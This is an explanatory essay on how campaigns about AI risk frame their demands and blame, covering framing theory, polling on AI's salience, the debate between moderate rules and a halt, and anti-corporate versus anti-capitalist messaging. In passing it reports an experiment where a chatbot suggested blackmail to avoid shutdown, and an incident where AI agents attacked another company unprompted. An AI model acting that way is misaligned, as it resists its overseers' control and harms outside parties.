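# How Campaigns on AI Risk Frame Their Message, and What That Does to Public Support

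## What framing is, and who is campaigning on AI risk

Campaigns on AI risk try to win public and political support for limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Several of the best-known groups formed in 2023 and 2024, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They warn of dangers ranging from human extinction, caused by systems that nobody can control, to lost jobs, harm to children and the spread of data centres. Campaigners disagree about what to tell the public. Some ask for rules and testing, while others want development to stop. Some blame the companies that build AI, while others blame the economic system in which those companies compete. Social scientists call such choices framing, and have studied them in many earlier movements, including those against nuclear weapons and the death penalty.

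### What a frame is

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, so that the text promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned it as atheistic aggression and endorsed US support for the other side.

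A frame also influences people through what it leaves out. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two programmes by how many people would die (400 for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody would and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would), only 22% chose the certain option.

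That famous result transfers poorly to campaigns. Both versions of the disease problem described identical outcomes, so only the wording could have changed people's answers. But "test AI models before release" and "stop training AI models" are different policies. If one wins more support than the other, part of the gap comes from framing and part from real preferences about what governments should do.

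Sociologists who study social movements divide up the work of a frame a little differently, because a movement wants people to join in as well as to agree. The usual scheme comes from David Snow and Robert Benford, who set it out in 1988. In their later review of the field, Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, name three tasks:

- Diagnostic framing names a problem and says who or what is to blame for it.
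- Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for getting there.
- Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves.

An invented leaflet shows all three. "AI companies are racing to build machines that they do not know how to control. Parliament should ban the training of more powerful models until independent scientists can show that it is safe. Write to your MP before the vote in March, because a few dozen letters can change an MP's mind." The first sentence is the diagnosis, in which the problem is loss of control and the companies are to blame. The ban in the second sentence is the remedy. The last sentence supplies the motive, without which a reader could agree with the leaflet and still do nothing.

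The leaflet also omits much, including the benefits of AI, the jobs it may replace and government funding for it. It uses an extinction frame, meaning a message that leads with the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently escapes human control. A campaign could call for the same ban in a leaflet that opens with a proximate harm, meaning one that is happening now or close to home, such as lost jobs, damage to children or a data centre at the end of the road.

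Benford studied activists in the US nuclear disarmament movement and found four kinds of appeal: how severe the threat was, how urgent it was, how effective action would be, and whether people had a duty to take part. Talk of severity and urgency weakened the activists' own sense that they could achieve anything, and they compensated by emphasizing duty. An AI campaign that leads with extinction may also make people feel that they can't achieve anything, but Benford studied people already active against nuclear weapons, so the findings are weak evidence of how a general audience would respond to messages about AI.

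Benford and Snow propose that whether a frame takes hold with its audience depends on how credible it is and how closely it relates to people's lives. A frame is more credible when the group's conduct matches its words, when people can point to events that seem to support the claim, and when the speaker has some standing. Peace groups had a retired admiral, Eugene Carroll, speak at rallies for that last reason. A frame is closer to people's lives when it touches beliefs that matter to them, matches their daily experience and fits the familiar stories of their culture. Benford and Snow present most of these links as hypotheses, and they note that few researchers have studied failed attempts at framing. Their scheme is useful for analyzing messages, but it can't predict which one will succeed.

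### The campaigning groups

Four organisations represent most of the positions in the dispute. In November 2025, the AI politics newsletter Transformer profiled three of them in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that ControlAI, one of the three, has criticised at length.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is a network of local organisations. It wants governments to enforce a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and it holds small protests outside AI companies' offices.

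Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. The group grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag, referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Stop AI wants nobody ever to build AGI, and it uses civil disobedience to press that demand, mainly on OpenAI and its rivals.

ControlAI, also founded in 2023, is an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. It asks legislators for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It runs advertising campaigns, and once flew a blimp over an international summit on AI safety, but it does not organise demonstrations.

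The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, is the oldest of the four. It asks governments and regulators to curb the power of the largest technology firms, partly through competition law. Its reports are mostly about harms to workers and the public today, with little on extinction.

### Demand, culprit and tactic

People who call an AI campaign "radical" may mean its demand, the culprit it names, or the tactic it uses. The demand and the culprit are part of the campaign's frame. The tactic is conduct, which a group can change without changing its message.

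Campaigners who use a reformist frame ask for rules, testing or oversight and accept that AI development will continue. Those who use a radical frame ask for a halt or a ban, or for a change in the economic system behind AI. Campaigners who use an anti-corporate frame blame particular companies, their leaders or their political power, while those who use an anti-capitalist frame blame the profit system and treat the companies as one of its products. Tactics range from petitions and letters through lawful marches to blockades.

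PauseAI and Stop AI make similar demands but use different tactics. PauseAI wants to pause development of the most advanced AI systems, while Stop AI wants to end it permanently. PauseAI US stresses that it is nonviolent and follows the law. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action.

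Campaigns can also pair a reformist demand with a forceful tactic. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly to win safeguards against AI-written scripts and digital replicas of performers. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 essay by the research group Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence, counts those strikes among the few visible acts of resistance to AI. A strike is costly for everyone involved and about as forceful as lawful protest gets, yet these strikers sought limits on how studios use AI, not on its development.

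Campaigners who share a goal can also disagree about what to blame. Benford found that peace groups in the 1980s all opposed nuclear weapons but quarrelled bitterly over the cause of the danger. They variously blamed the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, an outdated system of rival states, and one or both superpowers. The American movement against the death penalty split over the remedy, with one wing working to abolish capital punishment and the other defending condemned prisoners one at a time. Similarly, an AI campaign could blame capitalism and ask only for a tax on AI profits, or blame a single chief executive and ask for a worldwide ban.

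Some combinations of diagnosis and remedy are still more likely than others. Benford and Snow cite research in which a group's diagnosis tended to narrow the remedies it thought reasonable. Someone who blames the danger on one reckless company will seldom conclude that capitalism should be abolished. This pattern can make evidence harder to interpret. If a message that blames capitalism and demands a ban does badly in a test, that result alone cannot show whether the blame or the ban put people off.

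Outsiders also confuse these groups and their positions, and the groups know it. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from a person with links to Stop AI. Stop AI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US was not involved, but it still issued a statement that it does not work with Stop AI. PauseAI supporters also complained to Transformer that the label "anti-AI" misrepresented a group that includes many technology enthusiasts, and Transformer updated its guide to clarify that not all the groups oppose all forms of AI.

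### Breadth, mobilisation and salience

When campaigners claim that a message "works", they can mean that many people agree with it or that many people act on it. Breadth of support is the share of the public, across parties and classes, that agrees with a message or demand. Mobilisation is the step from agreement to action, such as signing, writing to a representative, donating, joining or marching. Benford and Snow take a similar distinction from the sociologist Bert Klandermans and describe mobilisation as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades". Ketelaars (2016) explains in *What strikes the responsive chord* that diagnosis and remedy mostly build agreement, while motivational framing prompts people to act.

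A message that persuades fewer people can still win more active supporters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the public accept a mild message and 0.5% of those people act on it. The campaign gains 0.35% of the public as active supporters. If a sharper message persuades only 40% but 2% of them act, the campaign gains 0.8% of the public.

| Invented message | Share who accept it | Share of those who act | Active share of the public | Active people among 50 million adults |
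|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 175,000 |
| Sharp | 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 400,000 |

The less popular message produces more than twice as many active people as the mild one. About 1.1% of the mild message's supporters would have to act for it to match that number. A poll that measured only agreement would mislead a group trying to fill a march, because it would rank the mild message higher.

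Breadth still has value. A legislator who reads polls may care more about the 70% than about the size of a crowd. Some of the 60% whom the sharp message failed to persuade may also be angry enough to organise against it, and the sum above leaves them out. Which figure matters more depends on whether the campaign next needs a vote in Parliament or volunteers.

The third quantity is salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. (Entman uses the word differently, for the prominence of a piece of information within a text.) A voter can favour strict rules on AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices. For this reason, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, put salience at the centre of campaign strategy. They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions settle the policy among themselves,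 which on AI favours a well-funded technology lobby. The paper advocates public mobilisation, and two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation.

Framing is only part of what builds a movement. Social Change Lab lists five conditions for a movement to grow quickly: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. A good message helps with the grievance and the story, but it does not bring in money or cause a triggering event. In June 2025, the group saw scattered protests over AI but no mass movement.

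### Public worry about AI and its rank among issues

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said too fast. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported in March 2026 that 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% had little or no such concern.

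Voters have also become more worried about AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years. Worry rose most among voters under 30 and among liberals, by 13 points each.

British opinion is moving the same way, but more slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,055 UK adults that June. It found that 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. More than four in ten said they deliberately limit their use of AI. Support for regulation in general is strong in both countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that this support was unrelated to political ideology across the seven countries it surveyed.

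AI ranks far lower among other issues than a campaigner might expect from these numbers. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters in the United States how much each of 16 issues mattered to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, compared with 84% for the economy and 68% for healthcare. More Democratic voters (54%) than Republican voters (34%) called it very important.

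Very few people name AI when they have to think of an issue unaided. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 US adults to name the most important problem facing the country. Of these, 28% named government and poor leadership, and 12% named immigration. Less than 0.5% named "Advancement of computers/technology", which is broader than AI but the closest category to it. However, nearly every cause gets a low share on an open question like this. Only 1% named the environment and climate change, despite a mass movement that has lasted years. Gallup's categories may also hide some concern about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to a machine could well answer "unemployment".

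In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Nobody appears to have asked the same question since, so there is no direct measure of whether AI has risen relative to other issues. Even a rough comparison is impossible for Britain, because the King's College London figures measure worry about AI but do not compare it with other issues.

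Two surveys provide limited evidence for the United States. In the Pew survey, 44% of voters called AI very important, slightly more than the 41% who said so of environment and climate policy. Seismic's respondents had put AI below climate change, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Pew polled only American voters and asked about their vote. The order also depends on party. Democratic voters put climate well ahead of AI (66% to 54%), and AI comes out ahead overall because so few Republican voters (15%) call climate very important. Gallup asks the same question every month for its *Most Important Problem* series. From January to September 2026, technology made up less than 0.5% of answers in every month except April, August and September, when it reached 1%, or about a dozen people in a sample of 1,200.

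## The arguments for moderate demands and for demanding a halt

Most people in the United States and Britain want governments to regulate AI, but few rank it among their main concerns. Campaigners who favour moderate demands think legislators can already use this public support, and that a more extreme campaign could damage it. Those who want a halt think politicians can safely ignore that support, and that only a large demand backed by organised voters will change this.

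### The case for moderate demands

Rules and testing are already popular. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72% of British respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A campaign for testing can therefore concentrate on legislators and put little effort into changing public opinion. Felix de Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause on AGI is also broadly popular with Americans, and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. If he is right, campaigners do not need to moderate their demands to make them popular. Support for a pause could still weaken more than support for testing once opponents argued that a pause would eliminate jobs or let China take the lead.

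Moderates can also offer legislators specific measures to vote on. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires transparency and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, so other parliaments have wording to copy. A law to halt development would have to define which systems it covers, who inspects the data centres and what happens when a company moves abroad. PauseAI accepts that this work is necessary but leaves most of it to policy organisations. It thinks politicians have enough proposals but too little reason to act on them. Its organisers describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support.

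Modest wording can win support from both left and right. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The priorities included keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable, which few people in either party would oppose. PauseAI US also wants support from both parties, and de Simone says that AI campaigners must do everything they can to avoid the partisan split that overtook climate change. But moderate campaigners still face hostility. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to Trump call the whole AI safety community "doomers".

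Finally, moderate demands let campaigns keep the support of sympathetic insiders. A researcher at an AI company can ask for outside testing and keep her job, but she could hardly campaign to shut her employer down. Advocates of a halt answer that this closeness to the companies has drawbacks. De Simone complains that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good and bad, although all of them are in the same race. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many advocates risk being too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

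### The record of the insider approach

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. Their grants helped create a supply of specialists who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

Transformer credits this approach with three gains in government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime for AI. Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies. Advocates working within regulatory bodies in Brussels championed the testing and transparency requirements that went into the AI Act. Safety researchers inside AI companies also won significant computing power for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the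 goals people intend.

Much of this did not last. Trump rescinded Biden's order. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by at least a year, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Superalignment, OpenAI's best-known alignment research team, lasted less than a year. The British institute remains intact and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

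Some of the losses happened because a president can easily cancel a predecessor's order. Insiders have since made up some of these losses in the United States, but again without a law. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that favours outside scrutiny of their work. A moderate can conclude from this record that the next gains must be written into law, while an advocate of a halt can conclude that no gain is safe until voters would punish a politician for reversing it. The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

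### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would put even the surviving gains at risk. He was writing in September 2025, as several groups were turning to the public.

He first argues that misuse and loss of control are too complicated to build a movement on, so organisers would have to recruit people by borrowing grievances they already have, such as lost jobs, environmental damage, inequality and dislike of technology companies. Some organisers deny that they would be borrowing anything. In Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that worries about jobs, surveillance and children all stem from the same problem, which is that investors and executives hold great power and answer to nobody. John Sherman,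 president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but is willing to reach that subject by "side roads".

McCoy and Sherman are right only if people who join over one grievance will also back limits on training, and some may not. For example, if a company moves its planned data centre to the next county, the neighbours who opposed it have won, but the company still trains the same model.

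Leicht also doubts that such a movement would stay on course. Supporters judge success by whether they get the specific thing they asked for, so leaders who change the demand seem to betray them. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. AI policy also goes out of date quickly. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations for training a model, its demand would be unworkable today. Leicht expects a movement with an outdated demand and no visible progress to drift towards the grievances that brought its members in.

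PauseAI has tried to guard against this. Its chapters must follow a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. The demand may also stay relevant for longer than Leicht suggests, because "nothing more powerful than today's systems" contains no number that can go out of date. But PauseAI also says that the pause is only a tool and that it would support a better one if it found one, which is the change of course that Leicht thinks a mass movement can't make.

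His last argument is that the movement would discredit others in two ways, the first of which concerns public opinion. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. Had AI safety groups organised it, supporters of the ban could have called it astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that poses as a popular one. He argues that politicians treat the few thousand people who turn up as a sign of a wider mood rather than as a group to win over, and that the sign is worthless if somebody paid for it. Advocates of mobilisation reply that the mood is real. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, sees his task as telling people who already agree with him that they have a voice.

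The other danger is guilt by association, because many people would know AI safety only through its loudest protesters. This has partly happened. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed it on the rhetoric of "doomers". More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a warning about AI three months later, so the attack can't have put everyone off speaking about the subject. It may still have reduced support for the cause, but nobody can measure by how much.

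McCoy's broadest reply is that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and organised groups will shape the result. If those who fear extinction stay out of politics, the law will not reflect their concern. Leicht does want some organised support, but from narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. He holds up as a model Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He admitted to Transformer that he had no solution to the huge gap in understanding between AI insiders and everyone else.

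### The case for demanding a halt

The first argument for demanding a halt is about honesty. Listeners judge how serious a danger is partly by what the speaker wants done about it. An engineer who believed a bridge was about to collapse would close it. If she asked for yearly inspections instead, drivers would assume it was sound. In the same way, someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but asks for transparency reports misstates the danger and gives people a reason to doubt it.

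Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to stop work on superhuman AI everywhere, because they think it makes no difference which company or country builds it first. Morgan (2026) reported in UnHerd that members of Stop AI carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" to press the group's demand for a ban.

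People who warn of a danger can undermine the warning by their own conduct, as well as by making only mild demands. In a survey of AI safety experts that Transformer describes, the researcher Daniel Filan asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people who were very worried about climate change. His question supports the case for demanding a halt, because the best-known warnings about AI have often come from people who build it.

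Moderates reply that a large claim can invite disbelief too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A listener who trusts those experts may dismiss both the warning and the demand.

Fear may also make people turn away, and Stop AI came to share this view. Matthew Hall, its leader since autumn 2025, said that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". The group now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses alongside extinction, but it still demands a ban.

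The honesty argument also applies only to people who share its premise, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does not share it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small, so when he asks for careful development, he is asking for what he thinks the danger requires. A campaigner who expects extinction has to say so if asked, but honesty does not require her to demand everything at once. She can support a testing law and say openly that it is not enough.

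The next argument, made by PauseAI, is that a movement can't rally behind a carefully balanced set of policies and needs one clear demand that people can repeat. Leicht partly agrees, since he thinks transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too small to mobilize many people. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind a single policy. He also sees it as a warning, because nobody could win those voters over to another cause afterwards.

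"Pause AI" is a clear slogan, but it doesn't specify how long the pause would last or who would decide when it ends. The protesters who gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 made the more qualified demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. It's impossible to tell whether a blunter demand would have drawn more people.

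Supporters of a halt also argue that a large demand makes smaller ones look more moderate, because people tend to judge a proposal against the others they have heard. Licences for AI companies look extreme if they are the strictest idea in a debate, but they look like a compromise next to a worldwide ban. A campaigner who asks for a ban may therefore widen the Overton window, the range of ideas that a politician can safely support, even if a ban is never adopted. PauseAI sees this as mainly the role of groups more confrontational than itself.

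Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only while the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts the public would see them that way in AI safety, where the same funders may support both. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals can help a whole movement or damage its reputation, particularly if they turn violent. Experiments on other causes have found both effects.

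### ControlAI's mixture of the two

ControlAI falls between the two sides. Its statement for British parliamentarians names the risk of extinction, so it passes the honesty test, but the group asks only for binding rules, which legislators know how to make. A member of parliament can sign without endorsing a halt or appearing beside protesters. Advocates of a halt can object that politicians risk little by signing, and that signing is a much weaker commitment than voting against the industry.

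ControlAI reaches the public mainly through other people's audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public has a "massive awareness gap" and gets much of its information from new media.

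Watching a video doesn't mean agreeing with it or acting on it, and even the presenters may remain unconvinced. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said he takes all sides seriously but leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly. Paid videos also raise Leicht's worry about astroturfing again, since an opponent can point to the sponsor.

Competition for viewers also complicates the honesty argument. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for his own channel, described one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, it went on to draw 10 million views. The incentive he describes is to feature the most frightening accurate detail in a document, whether or not it is representative.

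### How the line moved in 2026

Calls to slow AI down were once considered radical. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking companies to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he saw little sense in a pause at the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have learned little about how dangerous AI behaves by studying them during a pause.

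By June 2026 Anthropic's CEO wanted governments to require testing and to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also said it would ask governments and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw a business strategy, in which the company draws regulators' attention to the frontier of AI while racing towards it.

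In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that their capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

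That headline overstates the request, because the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who would himself go further, explains how the wording persuaded so many of them to sign. He says the drafters asked only for preparation, chose "pacing" over words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and did not spell out the full danger. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the risk is or when to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee signed although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Encode, the narrow group that Leicht had held up as a model, helped to organise the statement.

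In September, Amodei went beyond the statement and called for slower progress now. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace, and that the United States seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman backed him. Trump refused, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

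Amodei wants to slow AI research by making companies wait, but he opposes a halt. He said in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

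A 90-day wait would slow a company much less than a halt would. As a simplified example, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days, or about six in three years. If the wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, the company would produce about four in that time, compared with none under a halt.

| Who | Demand | Does work on stronger models continue? |
|---|---|---|
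| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban on AGI | No |
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the most advanced general systems | Not until developers can keep them under control |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing automated AI research if needed | Yes, at full speed for now |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators and coordinated limits on the pace | Yes, more slowly |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A US law with a speed limit on AI that builds AI | Yes, with a wait between models |

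Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human ability. Google had released four new models since mid-October.

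Critics on both sides were unimpressed. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but not for controlling the officials who would regulate it. On the more worried side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported several of the proposals but called even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Critics could also point to Anthropic's conduct. Early in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

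Industry leaders now also call for slower AI development, so only the demand to stop distinguishes the radical side. Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down are that AI began to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. Campaigners for a halt may instead want to claim the leaders' position as proof that large demands shift opinion. The choice of the word "pacing" fits two accounts of what campaigners contributed. Three years of demands for a pause may have made a slower pace look moderate, or they may have made insiders unwilling to sign a statement that used the word "pause".

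### The factual claims that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether careful developers can make advanced AI safe enough. Amodei believes they can, and that researchers can now learn enough from studying today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that any company that builds superintelligence with methods like today's will kill everyone, however careful it is. A halt would delay cures for disease for little gain in safety if Amodei is right, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a slower pace would only postpone the deaths.

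The two sides also disagree about whether governments could enforce a halt. Amodei expects authoritarian states to carry on and build powerful AI first. PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every country, and argues that the race continues partly because everyone assumes it must. It notes that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed warnings about catastrophic risk. Beijing's position is unclear. Its state press attacked Amodei's plan in September, the same month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

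The two sides also disagree about what small laws lead to. Moderates expect a testing law to create inspectors, evidence and habits that make a stricter law easier later. Advocates of a halt fear that companies will use such a law to look safe while they carry on, which critics call safetywashing.

The two sides' remaining disagreements are about how people respond to campaigns. People who make the honesty argument assume that a mild demand makes the public take a warning less seriously, while moderates assume that an extreme claim does. Leicht predicts that politicians will ignore letters from a movement that donors set up, whereas PauseAI predicts that they will count the letters and worry about the next election.

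## The arguments for blaming companies and for blaming capitalism

Campaigners also disagree about whether to blame the companies that build AI (the anti-corporate frame) or the competition for profit that drives them (the anti-capitalist frame). An invented message shows how little the wording has to change:

> You never agreed to let anyone build AI that could take your job or escape human control. **A handful of AI companies** made that choice for you because **their bosses put** profit before safety. Parliament should decide which systems are too dangerous to build.

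> You never agreed to let anyone build AI that could take your job or escape human control. **Capitalism** made that choice for you, because **it puts** profit before safety. Parliament should decide which systems are too dangerous to build.

The two versions differ only in the words in bold. Both contain a complaint about profit and the same demand, so a reader who likes one and dislikes the other is reacting to what each one blames. Blaming companies gives readers somebody to be angry with, which blaming capitalism doesn't, but it also suggests that better bosses would solve the problem.

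A longer message could not easily keep the same demand, because the two diagnoses lead to different remedies.

| | Blaming companies | Blaming capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the danger | A few firms take risks and resist rules | Competition for profit pushes every firm to take risks |
| Remedies that follow | Legal liability, outside inspection, break-ups, limits on lobbying | Public ownership, workers' control, AI research that need not make a profit |
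| If the most reckless firm closed | The danger would fall | A rival would take its place |

### The case against the companies

Few companies can build the most powerful AI systems. *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's main 2025 report, lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on larger firms for money. Inspectors can visit these six companies, courts can fine them and protesters can stand outside their offices, none of which is possible with an economic system.

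A protest is also easier to follow when it names an opponent. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) explains. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that journalists had cared more about her group's conflict with Meta than about what governments should do. She planned to protest at OpenAI next, partly because she thought people understand a complaint better when they know who is involved.

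Elmore also compared AI with oil to show how hard it has become to tell AI activists from insiders. Climate activists know that oil executives are their opponents, whereas AI campaigners often share friends, funders and former employers with the people they campaign against.

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), journalist Garrison Lovely's cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, compares AI companies to oil companies, which also knew about the harm they were doing. Lovely recounts that ExxonMobil's scientists had established by 1977 that its product was warming the climate, and that the company then lied to the public about it. AI executives have been more open. Sam Altman said in January 2023 that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". But when senators asked him a similar question under oath four months later, he did not mention extinction.

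The two industries may be more alike in how they seek influence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares oil companies' sponsorship of Hollywood films with technology companies' funding of research and civil society. One example is the Partnership on AI, which technology firms set up to study good practice. Several of the Partnership's academic and non-profit members eventually concluded that they were there to make it look legitimate and that nobody was listening to them.

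AI companies also lobby against regulation, including the kind they say they want. Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. Lovely reports that Altman also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if EU rules became too burdensome, though he soon withdrew the threat. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, lobbied unsuccessfully to keep systems like ChatGPT out of the EU's AI Act. The campaign group LobbyControl estimated that technology firms spent €113 million on lobbying the EU that year. In a later Jacobin article, Lovely blamed an industry pressure campaign for California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

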